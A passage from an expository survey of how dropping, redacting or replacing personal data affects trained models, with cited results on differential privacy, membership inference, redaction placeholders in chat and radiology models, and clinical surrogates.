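Differentially private training (DP-SGD) lowers accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained models to recognize handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the 8s and 99% on the 2s, which were still plentiful. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=6.23$, accuracy was 77% on the 8s and 98% on the 2s.

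Each batch of 256 examples contained only two or three 8s. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits, so clipping shortened the gradients of the 8s most. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%. Adding noise reduced it to 77%, because the few remaining 8s in each batch could not outweigh the noise. Dropping most of a group's examples therefore harms the group, and training with differential privacy afterward harms it further.

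In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) found that how unevenly private training reduces performance across groups depends on the dataset and the performance measure. On an income-prediction dataset, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy, but not in how well the model ranked people by income. An earlier study had suggested that the uneven effect disappears when developers choose training settings specifically for private training. Demelius and colleagues found that this often improves the trade-off but does not reliably remove the uneven effect, and that trying out settings on the private data also leaks some information.

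Medical data contain many kinds of rare cases, and early results on such data were poor. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) measured performance on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strong privacy protection lowered the score for predicting deaths in intensive care from 0.82 to 0.60, and the score for finding diseases on chest X-rays from 0.84 to 0.49. The gaps between demographic groups did not widen significantly, probably because the models performed so badly for everyone. A separate analysis of influence found that Black patients' training data became less helpful for predictions about other Black patients.

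Private training lowers performance much less when the model has already learned from similar images. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. On the same scale, expressed from 0 to 100, training with $\varepsilon\le 1$ lowered the score by 17.8 points when the model had first learned from labelled everyday photographs and by 5.1 points when it had first learned from labelled chest X-rays. Starting with chest X-rays also gave the best results for the worst-performing demographic subgroup. But the X-rays used for this first stage had no privacy guarantee, and training that stage privately as well lowered the final score by about 5 points at the strictest setting.

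### Dropping some people's data can expose others

Dropping an example protects the person it describes, but can make the remaining people easier to identify. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's outputs to try to work out whether a particular example was in its training data. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, ran this attack on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled pictures. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data to measure how exposed each picture was.

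The attack was set to raise false alarms on only 0.01% of pictures outside the training data. At that setting, it correctly identified 1.5% of the pictures in the training data. The 5,000 most exposed pictures accounted for most of this, and the rate among the other 45,000 was 0.1%. When Carlini and colleagues dropped the 5,000 and trained new models, the rate for the same 45,000 pictures rose to 0.6%. Dropping the most exposed pictures reduced the overall rate by more than half, but the attack then identified the remaining pictures about six times as often.

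Dropping 5,000 random pictures had almost no effect on the attack. To test whether the models had spare capacity to memorize other pictures, the team replaced the 5,000 with unrelated pictures that had random labels, but this did not restore the protection. The effect was local. For one picture, removing ten carefully chosen others raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%. This fits the long-tail argument, because a picture may become the only one of its kind once the curator drops the few that resembled it.

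Language models show a similar effect. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted email addresses into encyclopedia text, each once, and fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on it. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, removed from the training data every address it produced, and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model produced addresses that the first had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four such rounds, and other prompts might still have produced some.

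Removing a random tenth of the addresses also led the model to reveal new ones. Random variation between training runs does not explain this, because models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses. The first model had already assigned unusually high probability to the addresses that surfaced later, so they were probably close to being memorized from the start. The team removed only addresses, not whole passages, so redaction can have this effect too.

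Removing a lot of personal information still reduces the total leakage. In another experiment by Borkar and colleagues, a model trained on all the addresses produced 283 of them, and a model trained on half produced 57. Addresses in both a smaller and a larger dataset were also usually safer in the smaller one. A curator should therefore expect dropping to help overall, but should test the final model for leaks again, because the removal may expose people who were safe before.

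### Reweighting and smaller units

Weighting each remaining example by $1/k$ corrects the mix of examples. In the film example, the curator kept a tenth of the portable films and nine tenths of the fixed ones. Weighting each portable film by 10 and each fixed film by $10/9$ makes each type count as 500 films again and restores the prevalence to 25%.

This requires the curator to know which groups the filter affected. OpenAI avoided listing them by training another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, with equal numbers from each. The weight of an image $x$ is

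$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

If the classifier estimates an 80% chance that an image comes from the unfiltered dataset, the image gets a weight of 4. OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier because a perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter removes and give all the remaining images the same weight, which would correct nothing. A simple classifier recognizes broad categories, such as pictures of women, and raises the weight of the images that remain in a category that lost many. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values, and a generator fine-tuned with the weights behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

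Reweighting cannot replace lost information. The 500 remaining films have an effective sample size of only about 180 by a standard measure, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. The 20 diseased patients on portable films now stand for 200, so one wrong label among them counts as ten. Reweighting also assumes that the remaining examples resemble the dropped ones from the same group. For example, 22% of the dropped documents mentioning "lesbian" were harmless, and these may have covered subjects that the remaining documents do not.

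Large weights can also weaken privacy. OpenAI notes that doubling an image's weight has much the same effect as including it twice, and found that all the training images its earlier models reproduced had near-duplicates in the dataset. A weight of 10 could therefore make the model more likely to memorize the 50 remaining portable films. A curator cannot simply combine reweighting with DP-SGD, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that DP-SGD's privacy guarantee does not hold for examples with extra weight.

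The curator can instead drop smaller units. Removing only the paragraphs that contain a listed word would have kept most of the long documents that C4 lost. Dropping sentences from clinical notes would keep at least part of nearly every patient's record, so the mix of patients would change much less. But the sentences with dates would disappear from each record, as in the note about Anna Weber, so a model would see few examples of how an illness develops over time. For an image such as a chest film, the smallest unit that contains the name is a patch of the picture, and removing that patch is redaction.

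## How redacted text changes a language model

Redaction keeps the examples that dropping would lose, so the mix of patients, topics and dialects in the data stays the same, but it damages the text. A language model learns to continue whatever text it trains on, so it learns to produce placeholders such as "___" or PERSON as it would any other word.

### Learning to write the placeholder

Names and dates are normally among the hardest words to predict. If a letter gives the year but no clue to the day, a model has a 1 in 365 chance of predicting the date correctly. After a curator replaces every date with DATE, the correct continuation is always the same, and the model soon gives it a probability close to 1. The trained model then writes DATE wherever a date belongs.

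Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured what this does to a chat model. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, with the replies, and assigned each one to an invented user with details such as a name, date of birth and email address. A language model then wrote further turns in which the user asks for help involving those details. A medical user might ask for an email to a doctor that gives a phone number, or for a list of hospitals near home, with search results included in the prompt, and a legal user might ask for a draft petition to a court.

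Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on the original conversations and, separately, on a copy that Presidio had redacted with typed placeholders. With 50 guesses, an attacker who knew only a person's name could get the right email address from the model 7.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 15.9% of the time after fine-tuning on the original medical conversations. Furukawa and Oprea report how much redaction hurt the models' performance, but not how much it reduced this leak.

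| Training text | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Answers without a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, original | 2.37 | 25.3 | 0.720 | 100% |
| Medical, redacted | 2.47 | 24.9 | 0.716 | 64.3% |
| Legal, original | 2.25 | 27.9 | 0.746 | 100% |
| Legal, redacted | 2.37 | 25.9 | 0.735 | 84.8% |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an answer that it did not train on, token by token:

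$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2.37 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 42% (a geometric mean over all $N$ tokens), and 2.47 means about 40%. BLEU measures how many runs of up to four words a generated answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the two answers, and equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The last measure is the share of turns needing personal details in which the answer contains no leftover placeholder.

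The first three measures average over whole answers, and most of the words in an answer are not personal details, so these measures change little when a model gets worse only at those details. If ten tokens of names and numbers in a 200-token email each became 2.3 times less probable and the other 190 stayed the same, the email's perplexity would rise from 2.37 to 2.47. An email that is correct except that it ends "Sincerely, PERSON" shares almost all of its word runs with the reference, though someone would have to fill in the name before sending it.

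The fourth measure also misses some errors, since an answer with the wrong phone number still counts as a success. The original text contained no placeholders, so the model trained on it was almost guaranteed to score 100%. The fall to 64.3% is good evidence that placeholders appear in answers, but the share of unusable answers may be higher.

The way developers fine-tune chat models probably makes the leak worse. The training loss counts only the assistant's answers. In the redacted data, the user's message gives a name as PERSON and the answer is signed PERSON, so the model gets no training in copying a real name from the question into the answer. If the detector masks a city in the answer but misses it in the question, the model learns to replace a city named in the question with a placeholder.

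Two changes should reduce the leak, though Furukawa and Oprea tested neither. The curator can skip the loss on every placeholder, as Rathi and Radford do with their hidden token, so that training never rewards the model for writing one. The curator can instead put the same invented name in the question and the answer, so that the model learns to copy names without learning a real one.

### Masks with the wrong label

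Presidio made many mistakes on these conversations. The table gives its results on the medical ones. The legal results are almost identical.

| Type | Precision | Recall, right label | Recall, any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phone number | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Location | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Date or time | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

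The detector left 38% of locations unmasked and mislabelled another 9%. It masked nearly every phone number but mislabelled about a fifth of them. It often labelled hospitals and law firms as PERSON or DATE_TIME.

Date masks were the least accurate, with almost seven wrong for every correct one. They wrongly replaced ZIP codes and medication quantities, among other things, so a reply such as "take 400 mg with food" could become "take DATE_TIME with food".

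False alarms under redaction remove little text, but the medical data show that it also matters which words they remove. This detector's errors fell mostly on numbers, which in a doctor's reply include the doses. Replacing a dose with DATE_TIME also labels it as a date, whereas "___" would only hide it. The curator can prevent many such errors by masking a number as a date only if it has the form of a date or follows words like "date of birth".

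Furukawa and Oprea did not train a model on perfectly masked text, so their figures do not separate the effect of the detector's mistakes from the effect of masking itself.

### People who share one mask

In one reasoning puzzle that Pal and colleagues used, seven friends each buy a book and then swap books in pairs, and the model must say which book one of them ends up with. Redaction replaces every friend's name with NAME, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of 2024, fell from 100% to 4.8%. That is below the 14% expected from guessing, because the model tended to point out the missing information instead of choosing an answer. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, sometimes assigned its own identities to the NAME tags and reasoned from those, occasionally reaching the right answer by luck. A newer model would do no better, since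 the text no longer contains the information needed.

Replacing different names with the same mask can corrupt training data. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a small language model, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. "Who is the mayor of Paris?" and "Who is the mayor of Rome?" both become "Who is the mayor of LOCATION?", but the pair is still labeled as having different meanings. A model trained on many such pairs learns that identical questions can have different meanings. BART's accuracy was 88.5% when the training and test questions were both redacted, compared with 90.4% with the original text.

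StarCoder 2, a code-writing model that the BigCode project released in 2024, was trained partly on discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe replacing each username with a number that identifies the participant within the conversation, instead of using a single shared mask. This preserves the information that, for example, the person who reported a bug is the one who later confirmed the fix. The numbering restarts with each conversation, as in the call transcripts of Zhang and colleagues. Lozhkov and colleagues had also filtered the discussions to favour those with at least two participants, which a single shared mask would damage most.

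### Dates, ages and places

Pal and colleagues repeated the tasks whose scores fell most, this time leaving in the kinds of detail each task needed. The scores are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in percent.

| Task | Original text | All types masked | Some types masked | Types masked in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven friends swapping objects | 100.0 | 4.8 | 93.0 | Places, organizations, dates |
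| Working out dates | 92.8 | 40.6 | 86.3 | Names |
| Arithmetic word problems | 96.9 | 44.6 | 90.1 | Names, places, organizations |
| Questions about long passages | 92.1 | 54.2 | 79.3 | Names, places, organizations |

Redaction lowers scores on arithmetic problems because they often depend on times and dates, such as how many hours somebody works in a week. Masking only names, places and organizations lowered those scores by about 7 points. Scores on questions about long passages recovered less, probably because some of those questions ask about a person or a team.

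Tools that detect personal details often label ages as dates. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) present a tool that removes personal details from text before a user sends it to a language model. In one example, "this is a 54-year-old female" becomes "this is a [DATE] female". The age matters little for the task they tested on such sentences, classifying what the doctor is trying to do. But a model trained to diagnose from notes redacted this way would lose one of the most useful facts about the patient.

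The chest X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR handles dates differently in its structured data and its reports. According to *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024), each patient's dates in the structured data are shifted by a random amount, to years between 2100 and 2200, which keeps the patient's visits in order. Dates in the reports are replaced with underscores. A researcher can therefore use the database to work out the time between two X-rays, but a model trained only on the reports gets just "compared with ___".

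### Tasks that lose little

Many tasks don't depend on names or dates. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned BART on several such tasks and compared three combinations of training and test text. The scores are accuracy or F1, in percent.

| Task | Original for both | Redacted for both | Original in training, redacted in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| What kind of contract clause is this? | 87.0 | 87.0 | 85.7 |
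| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.9 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 90.4 | 88.5 | 83.8 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 74.9 | 57.7 | 60.2 |

The amount of redaction does not explain the differences between tasks. The detector altered 86% of the training examples for film reviews and 94% of those for finding answers, yet the score did not drop on the first task and dropped 17 points on the second. A review that says "NAME is wonderful in this" is still clearly positive. But the answer to "Who wrote the treaty?" is a name, so redaction replaces the correct answer in the training data with a placeholder.

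Classifiers also perform almost as well on redacted court cases. Saha and colleagues trained three models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether the state had violated any article of the human rights convention. The documents average about 2,000 tokens and contain an average of 86 names, dates, places and organizations. The three models had F1 scores of 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84 on the original text, and 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82 with typed placeholders in the test documents. All three did worse on the documents with the most entities, with or without placeholders, because those documents are also longer and more complicated.

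Neither study trained on redacted text and tested on original text, the combination that matters most to a curator. Saha and colleagues did the reverse, and Pal and colleagues left this combination out because they saw no real-world use for it. But a chat model fine-tuned on redacted conversations is in this situation, since its users write real names and dates. The small losses in the table are encouraging for classification, where the model outputs a label and cannot write a placeholder, though they are weak evidence about models that write text.

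### Gaps in chest X-ray reports

The problem is clear in models that write radiology reports. MIMIC-CXR is one of the main datasets for training them, and its reports often compare a film with an earlier one whose date has been replaced with underscores.

Language models can reproduce the gaps that redaction leaves in their training text. *Knowledge Matters* (2021) includes reports that two versions of a model generated, and several contain the phrase "in comparison with the study of there is little change", with the date missing. The models had probably learned this from cleaned data. The original reports reproduced in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) have the same gaps, for example "unchanged from .", which suggests that a cleaning step had deleted the underscores. These individual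 examples show that the gaps can reach a model's output, but not how often they do.

Deleting the underscores is common practice. *CURA* (2026), a study of risk prediction from hospital discharge summaries, removed long runs of them to get cleaner text. That is reasonable for a model that only outputs a risk, but if a model writes text, it makes missing words harder to find in the output. A simple search finds every "___", but finding an unmarked gap, as in "the study of there is", takes a grammar check or a human reader.

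Some developers rewrite the reports instead. For *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), GPT-4o cleaned the reports and rewrote passages that a model could not predict from context, including electronic signatures, exact dates and times, and remarks that the radiologist had discussed the result with a colleague. The resulting sentences read normally and have no gaps for a model to imitate. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025) prompts a language model to delete any sentence containing a date, a name or an institution but to keep the patient's age and sex. This also leaves no gaps, but it deletes any finding that is in the same sentence as a date.

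### Comparisons with films the model has not seen

The sentence "In comparison with the study of there is little change" has a second fault, which redaction did not cause. A model that receives only the current film has no basis for writing "little change". Radiologists often compare a film with earlier ones, so a model trained on their reports makes the same comparisons even when no earlier film exists.

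Ramesh and colleagues searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "stable" and "previous", and found at least one in 76.3% of them. This overstates how many reports refer to earlier studies, because "change" also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes". *MAIRA-2* (2024) gives a rate of 40% for such references, and notes that they are rare in reports that say no comparison was available.

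Ramesh and colleagues built two tools to remove the comparisons. They edited 103 reports by hand and trained both tools on them, holding back a fifth for testing.

- Rewriting: a classifier flags each sentence that refers to an earlier film, and the language model GPT-3 rewrites it. This scored an F1 of 0.56.
- Word removal: a model labels every word "keep" or "remove", and a program deletes the second kind. This scored 0.84.

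The score compares the words each tool deleted with the words people deleted, which puts rewriting at a disadvantage. One original sentence began "There is again seen moderate congestive heart failure". GPT-3 shortened this to "Moderate congestive heart failure", which is good English but counts as deleting three words too many. The word remover wrote "There is seen moderate congestive heart failure vascular cephalization", which is closer to the reference but reads worse.

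The team chose word removal partly because it was cheaper than rewriting the whole dataset with GPT-3, which would have cost an estimated $16,560. The tool reduced the number of keywords from 259,376 to 82,074, but it sometimes deleted medical content along with the comparison. It removed the first word of "Recurrence of malignancy cannot be excluded", presumably because "recurrence" is a keyword. It also removed the verb from "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged", and the page for the finished dataset, *CXR-PRO* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022), warns users about such sentences.

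Some comparisons with an earlier report can't simply be deleted, because they contain the finding. A doctor who has the earlier report can tell from "Heart size is stable" whether the heart is enlarged. Deleting "stable" would remove that information, so the medical staff who edited the test reports had to replace it with a description of the heart's current state.

Retraining on the edited reports helped a little. The system, CXR-ReDonE, picks the existing reports or sentences that best match an X-ray instead of writing new text. Its scores on three measures of agreement with doctors' reports rose by 1% to 6% in every setting. The test reports also contained no comparisons, which gave an advantage to a system that avoids them.

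MAIRA-2 receives the earlier film, together with the part of the report that states whether the radiologist had one. The model can then base the report's comparison on that film, so the curator doesn't have to delete the comparison.

### Masks, typed placeholders and surrogates

Saha and colleagues compared three kinds of replacement on the court cases: typed placeholders, strings of random characters, and a uniform "XXXX". They conclude that typed placeholders do the least harm, but the evidence is weak. One of the three models scored 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84 with the three kinds, in that order, while another did best with "XXXX", scoring 0.84, 0.82 and 0.85. Scores varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between repetitions, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

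The stronger case for typed placeholders is that a curator can either keep them or replace them with invented values. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) used a program to replace the typed placeholders in 2,000 hospital notes with random values of the right type, such as an invented name for a name tag. Nobody can do this reliably with "___", because it does not show whether a name, a date or a hospital is missing. However, if the program draws each value separately, one patient may end up with several names in the same note, which numbered placeholders would prevent.

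Surrogates keep the training text similar to the text the model will process later. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, continued training BERT, a model that processes text but does not generate it, on about 2 million hospital notes with markers in place of identifiers. The new model was better at medical tasks. For example, its accuracy at judging whether one clinical statement follows from another rose from 77.6% to 80.8%. But when it was tested on finding identifiers in notes with realistic invented names, its F1 fell from 93.9 to 91.5 on one test and from 92.8 to 92.6 on another. Alsentzer and colleagues attribute this to the training notes having markers where names would normally appear. They suggest putting invented identifiers in those notes, but did not try it. When they started from a version of BERT already trained on biomedical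 articles, the F1 fell by only 0.1 and 0.5 points. The extra training did not help the models find identifiers, but the evidence that it did harm comes mostly from one test.

Surrogates also hide the detector's mistakes. A name that the detector missed is obviously real in a report full of underscores, but looks like the others among invented names. *CheXpert Plus* (2024), another public set of chest X-ray reports, used surrogates for this reason, and people then checked every report. The detector had completely missed 23 of 853,878 identifiers and partly missed 841, together about 0.1%.

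Replacing a real detail with a realistic substitute can teach a model something false. Swapping one surname for another rarely matters, but a replacement town could place a patient with a tropical infection in northern Norway. A curator can avoid this by choosing replacement towns from the same region. Substitutes are also harder to spot than placeholders when a model repeats them. A user who finds PHONE_NUMBER in a draft email knows that something is missing, but may send an email with an invented number without noticing.

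## Redacting and dropping compared on the same text

Experiments that test only redaction or only dropping are hard to compare because they also differ in their data, models and tasks. A fairer test starts from one body of text, redacts one copy, drops examples from another and trains the same kind of model on each. The few teams that have done this disagree about how much dropping examples reduces the model's performance.

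### Four methods on small sets of hospital notes

In 2020, researchers at Stockholm University compared redacting and dropping on the same Swedish hospital notes. As Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) recount in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, the team either replaced identifiers with surrogates, a uniform mask or typed placeholders, or removed every sentence containing an identifier. Surrogates harmed the trained models least, and removing sentences harmed them most.

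The models were trained to find drugs, disorders, body parts and other clinical findings in the notes, using three small collections in which annotators had labelled about 19,400 such terms. Each model was a conditional random field, an older statistical method that labels words using features such as their spelling. It learned about Swedish and medicine only from its training notes.

The team ran the detector at five settings. The most balanced one found 92.8% of the sensitive words with a precision of 96.1%, and the most aggressive found 99.9% with a precision of 12.7%. About 3% of the words in the detector's own training corpus were sensitive, so the aggressive setting would flag roughly 24% of all words.

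The three kinds of redaction reduced performance only slightly at the first three settings, even though more than half of the words flagged at the third were false alarms. Sentence removal reduced performance more, and the loss grew faster as the detector became more aggressive. At the balanced setting, only 1% of the clinical terms overlapped with a flagged span, so redaction left nearly all of them in place. Sentence removal also deleted every clinical term that shared a sentence with an identifier. Two thirds of the sentences that gave a patient's age also named a disorder, as in "82 year old man with Alzheimers". Sentence removal reduced the models' ability to recognize disorders more than drugs, although drug recognition declined most overall.

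Some diseases were especially prone to false alarms. At every setting, the detector mistook the names in Sjögren's syndrome, von Willebrand disease and Graves' disease for surnames. Replacing the name with a surrogate then turns a real disease into one that does not exist, while removing the sentence deletes everything the doctor wrote about the disease there.

The advantage of surrogates over masks at the aggressive settings may come partly from the particular software used. Most false alarms involved the names of clinics and wards, and the surrogate program deliberately left some flagged words in that category unchanged, such as "hospital", while the masks covered them all.

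### Pretraining on two million records

Two years later, members of the same group repeated the comparison with far more text in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data* (Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2022). They started from a Swedish version of BERT that had learned general Swedish by predicting hidden words in newspapers, encyclopedia articles and government documents. They continued this training on 17.9 GB of text from over 2 million patient records, using one version with surrogates in place of identifiers and another without the sentences that contained identifiers. They compared the resulting models with one from an earlier project that had trained on the original records.

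The detector flagged 83.9 million spans in 49.7 million of the 364 million sentences, so sentence removal deleted 13.65% of the sentences. The spans were clustered, with an average of 1.69 in each affected sentence. If they had been spread across sentences at random, they would have affected about 21% of them. Removal shrank the dataset by about 19%, so the deleted sentences were about one and a half times as long as the rest. Longer sentences were more likely to be deleted, as were longer web pages under C4's word list.

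The team then fine-tuned each model on six tasks, always using unaltered notes. The table gives the F1 scores. In the first three tasks, the model makes a judgment about a whole document, and in the last three it marks particular words.

| Task | General Swedish model | Plus original records | Plus records with surrogates | Plus records with sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a diagnosis code | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
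| Judge how certain a diagnosis is | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Decide whether a drug caused the condition | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Find clinical terms | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| Find diagnoses and mark their certainty | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.672 |
| Find identifiers | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.929 |

Training on hospital records helped with every task, and both altered versions helped almost as much as the original. The clearest exception is the last row, where the model trained without the flagged sentences gained only about three fifths as much as the other two. Vakili and colleagues expected this because the filter was meant to remove every identifier, and so it removed the examples that teach a model what identifiers look like in a hospital note.

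Sentence removal also lowered the other two word-marking scores slightly, while the three document-level scores stayed within 0.001 of the original. This fits the 2020 result, because that experiment used only word-marking tasks. The evidence is weak, however, because the team trained one model on each version of the data and reported the best of three checkpoints for each task. Differences of 0.01 are about as large as the usual variation between repeated runs on these tasks.

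The two altered versions also had a small disadvantage. Their training text did not mark where one note ended and the next began, so some training passages joined sentences from different patients' notes. The model trained on the original records did not have this problem.

### Why sentence removal hurt only once

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably what the researchers deleted. In 2020 they removed labelled sentences, the only data from which the models could learn the task. In 2022 they removed unlabelled background text and left the labelled notes unchanged. A model that loses 49.7 million unlabelled sentences still has about 315 million others, which probably contain nearly everything it could have learned from the deleted ones, but a labelled sentence about a rare drug may be the only one the model has.

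The 2020 team suspected that the order of the work also mattered. They had removed sentences after annotation, which discarded finished labels. If annotators have time to label 5,000 sentences and the detector flags 13.65% of them, removing the flagged sentences after labelling leaves about 4,300 labelled examples. Removing them before labelling leaves 5,000, provided there is enough spare text to replace them. Either order loses the kinds of sentence that tend to contain identifiers, such as those that introduce a patient by age.

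The detectors also differed. The one in the 2022 experiment had a recall of 97% for names but only 35% for ages, 40% for phone numbers and 55% for full dates. Because it missed about two thirds of the ages, many of the sentences that pair an age with a disorder must have stayed in the data. This helped the model keep its medical knowledge but reduced privacy. A better detector would have deleted more text, and the experiment does not show how much medical knowledge the model would then have lost.

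The choice of model may also matter, because a pretrained model starts with knowledge of the language when it is trained on a small labelled dataset, and a conditional random field does not. In *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De-Identification*, Vakili and Dalianis (2022) partly tested this by fine-tuning a clinical BERT model on one of the three collections from the 2020 experiment. It scored 0.86 with surrogates in the notes and 0.85 with the originals, and the scores on two other tasks were equally close. But surrogates had lowered the older models' scores only slightly too, and the experiment did not include sentence removal. To separate the effect of the model from that of the amount of data, a further experiment would need to fine-tune a pretrained model on small labelled collections after sentence removal.

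Their paper also gives examples of how detector errors damage the text. A detector marked the Swedish words "Inga" (no), "Per" (per) and "Tages" (take) as first names, because all three are also names. In a note that begins "Inga", a surrogate could replace "no" with another name, so the note would no longer record that the finding is absent. Sentence removal would delete this correct negative finding. If many such sentences are removed, the remaining notes contain too few negative findings.

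### Surrogates at every stage

In the 2022 experiment, the labelled notes still contained real identifiers. Vakili and colleagues later replaced identifiers with surrogates in both the pretraining text and the labelled notes. They compared a model pretrained on original records with one pretrained on records with surrogates. They fine-tuned each model separately on three versions of the labelled notes, the original and two with surrogates made using different detectors. Five tasks and ten repetitions of each combination gave 300 fine-tuned models.

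Of 150 statistical tests, 24 showed a significant difference, while about seven or eight would be expected by chance if no real differences existed. None of the significant results favoured pretraining on original records. Surrogates in the labelled notes sometimes lowered performance. For the model pretrained on original records, the score for finding diagnoses and marking their certainty fell from 0.686 to 0.639 with the weaker of the two detectors. With the better detector it was 0.668, which was not significantly below 0.686.

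The evidence that surrogates don't harm the model is limited in two ways. The study compared only two pretrained models, so the slight advantage of the one trained on surrogates may be luck. The researchers also tested the models trained on altered notes with notes altered in the same way, but a hospital would use the models on real notes.

That mismatch can matter a lot when the task is to find identifiers. Vakili and colleagues cite an early study in which a detector trained on surrogates scored 0.728 on original text, while one trained on original text scored 0.862. They also cite a study of Swedish notes in which recall fell from 85% to 50%, mainly because the detector missed places, clinics and full dates. Surrogates that work well for medical tasks can therefore be poor training data for a detector of identifiers.

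### Web text with few identifiers

*Dolma* (2024) used both operations to build an open English corpus of three trillion tokens for pretraining language models. It searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with pattern rules, because a model-based detector such as Presidio would have been too slow for so much text. In web pages with up to five such items, it replaced each item with a special token, and it dropped pages with six or more. Because Reddit posts are short, it dropped any post that contained even one.

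They also trained small models, with about a billion parameters, on versions of the data with identifiers handled differently, and found no effect on benchmark scores. They note that this was expected, since masking affected only 0.02% of the web documents and dropping 0.001%. Even if masking had made every affected page useless, the model would have lost one page in 5,000, too few to change its scores noticeably.

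The result is therefore very weak evidence about denser data, such as the Swedish records, where the detector flagged more than one sentence in eight. The result also depends on what the creators searched for. They did not look for names, which appear on a large share of web pages, and dropping every page with a name would have removed much of the corpus. The benchmarks mostly test reading, common sense and school science, so they would not show whether the models wrote stray placeholders into letters or emails.

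Dolma masks identifiers in documents that have few of them and drops documents that have many, which is still a sensible rule for long documents. A page with one email address loses almost nothing when a placeholder replaces the address. A page with fifty may be a staff directory, and masking would turn it into a list of identical placeholders with little left to learn from. However, some documents with many identifiers are valuable, and a threshold on the count would drop long documents more often. A threshold on the share of masked words avoids this bias against long documents.

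Pal and colleagues tested a similar idea on text that was already redacted, by removing the most heavily redacted items. The language models they tested scored higher on questions about short passages and on arithmetic problems, but not on a set of questions about long passages, where many of the masked names were irrelevant to the question. This is weak evidence for a curator, because the team removed items from the test, not from the training data. Deleting questions that redaction has made unanswerable raises a model's score even if the model is no better.

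### Repeated addresses in company email

In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi, Borkar and Smith (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The emails contained 24,480 different addresses, and the most common one appeared 879 times. Models memorize repeated text more easily, so the team tried to make each address appear only once.

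They redacted by leaving the first occurrence of each address and replacing every later one with an invented address that kept one real part. For example, suzanne.adams@att.net could become suzanne.watterberg@google.com. They compared this with what they call deduplication, which deleted email headers that contained repeated addresses but kept the message bodies, so it dropped headers rather than whole emails.

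They prompted the models with 16,000 pieces of ordinary web text and counted the real addresses in the output. The table gives averages over 30 checkpoints from the training run. Lower is better in every column.

| Training emails | Real addresses produced | Perplexity, other Enron emails | Perplexity, encyclopedia text | Perplexity, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.308% (about 75) | 6.43 | 605 | 2,168 |
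| Later copies replaced | 0.049% (about 12) | 6.80 | 585 | 2,215 |
| Headers with repeated addresses deleted | 0.084% (about 21) | 7.96 | 532 | 1,848 |

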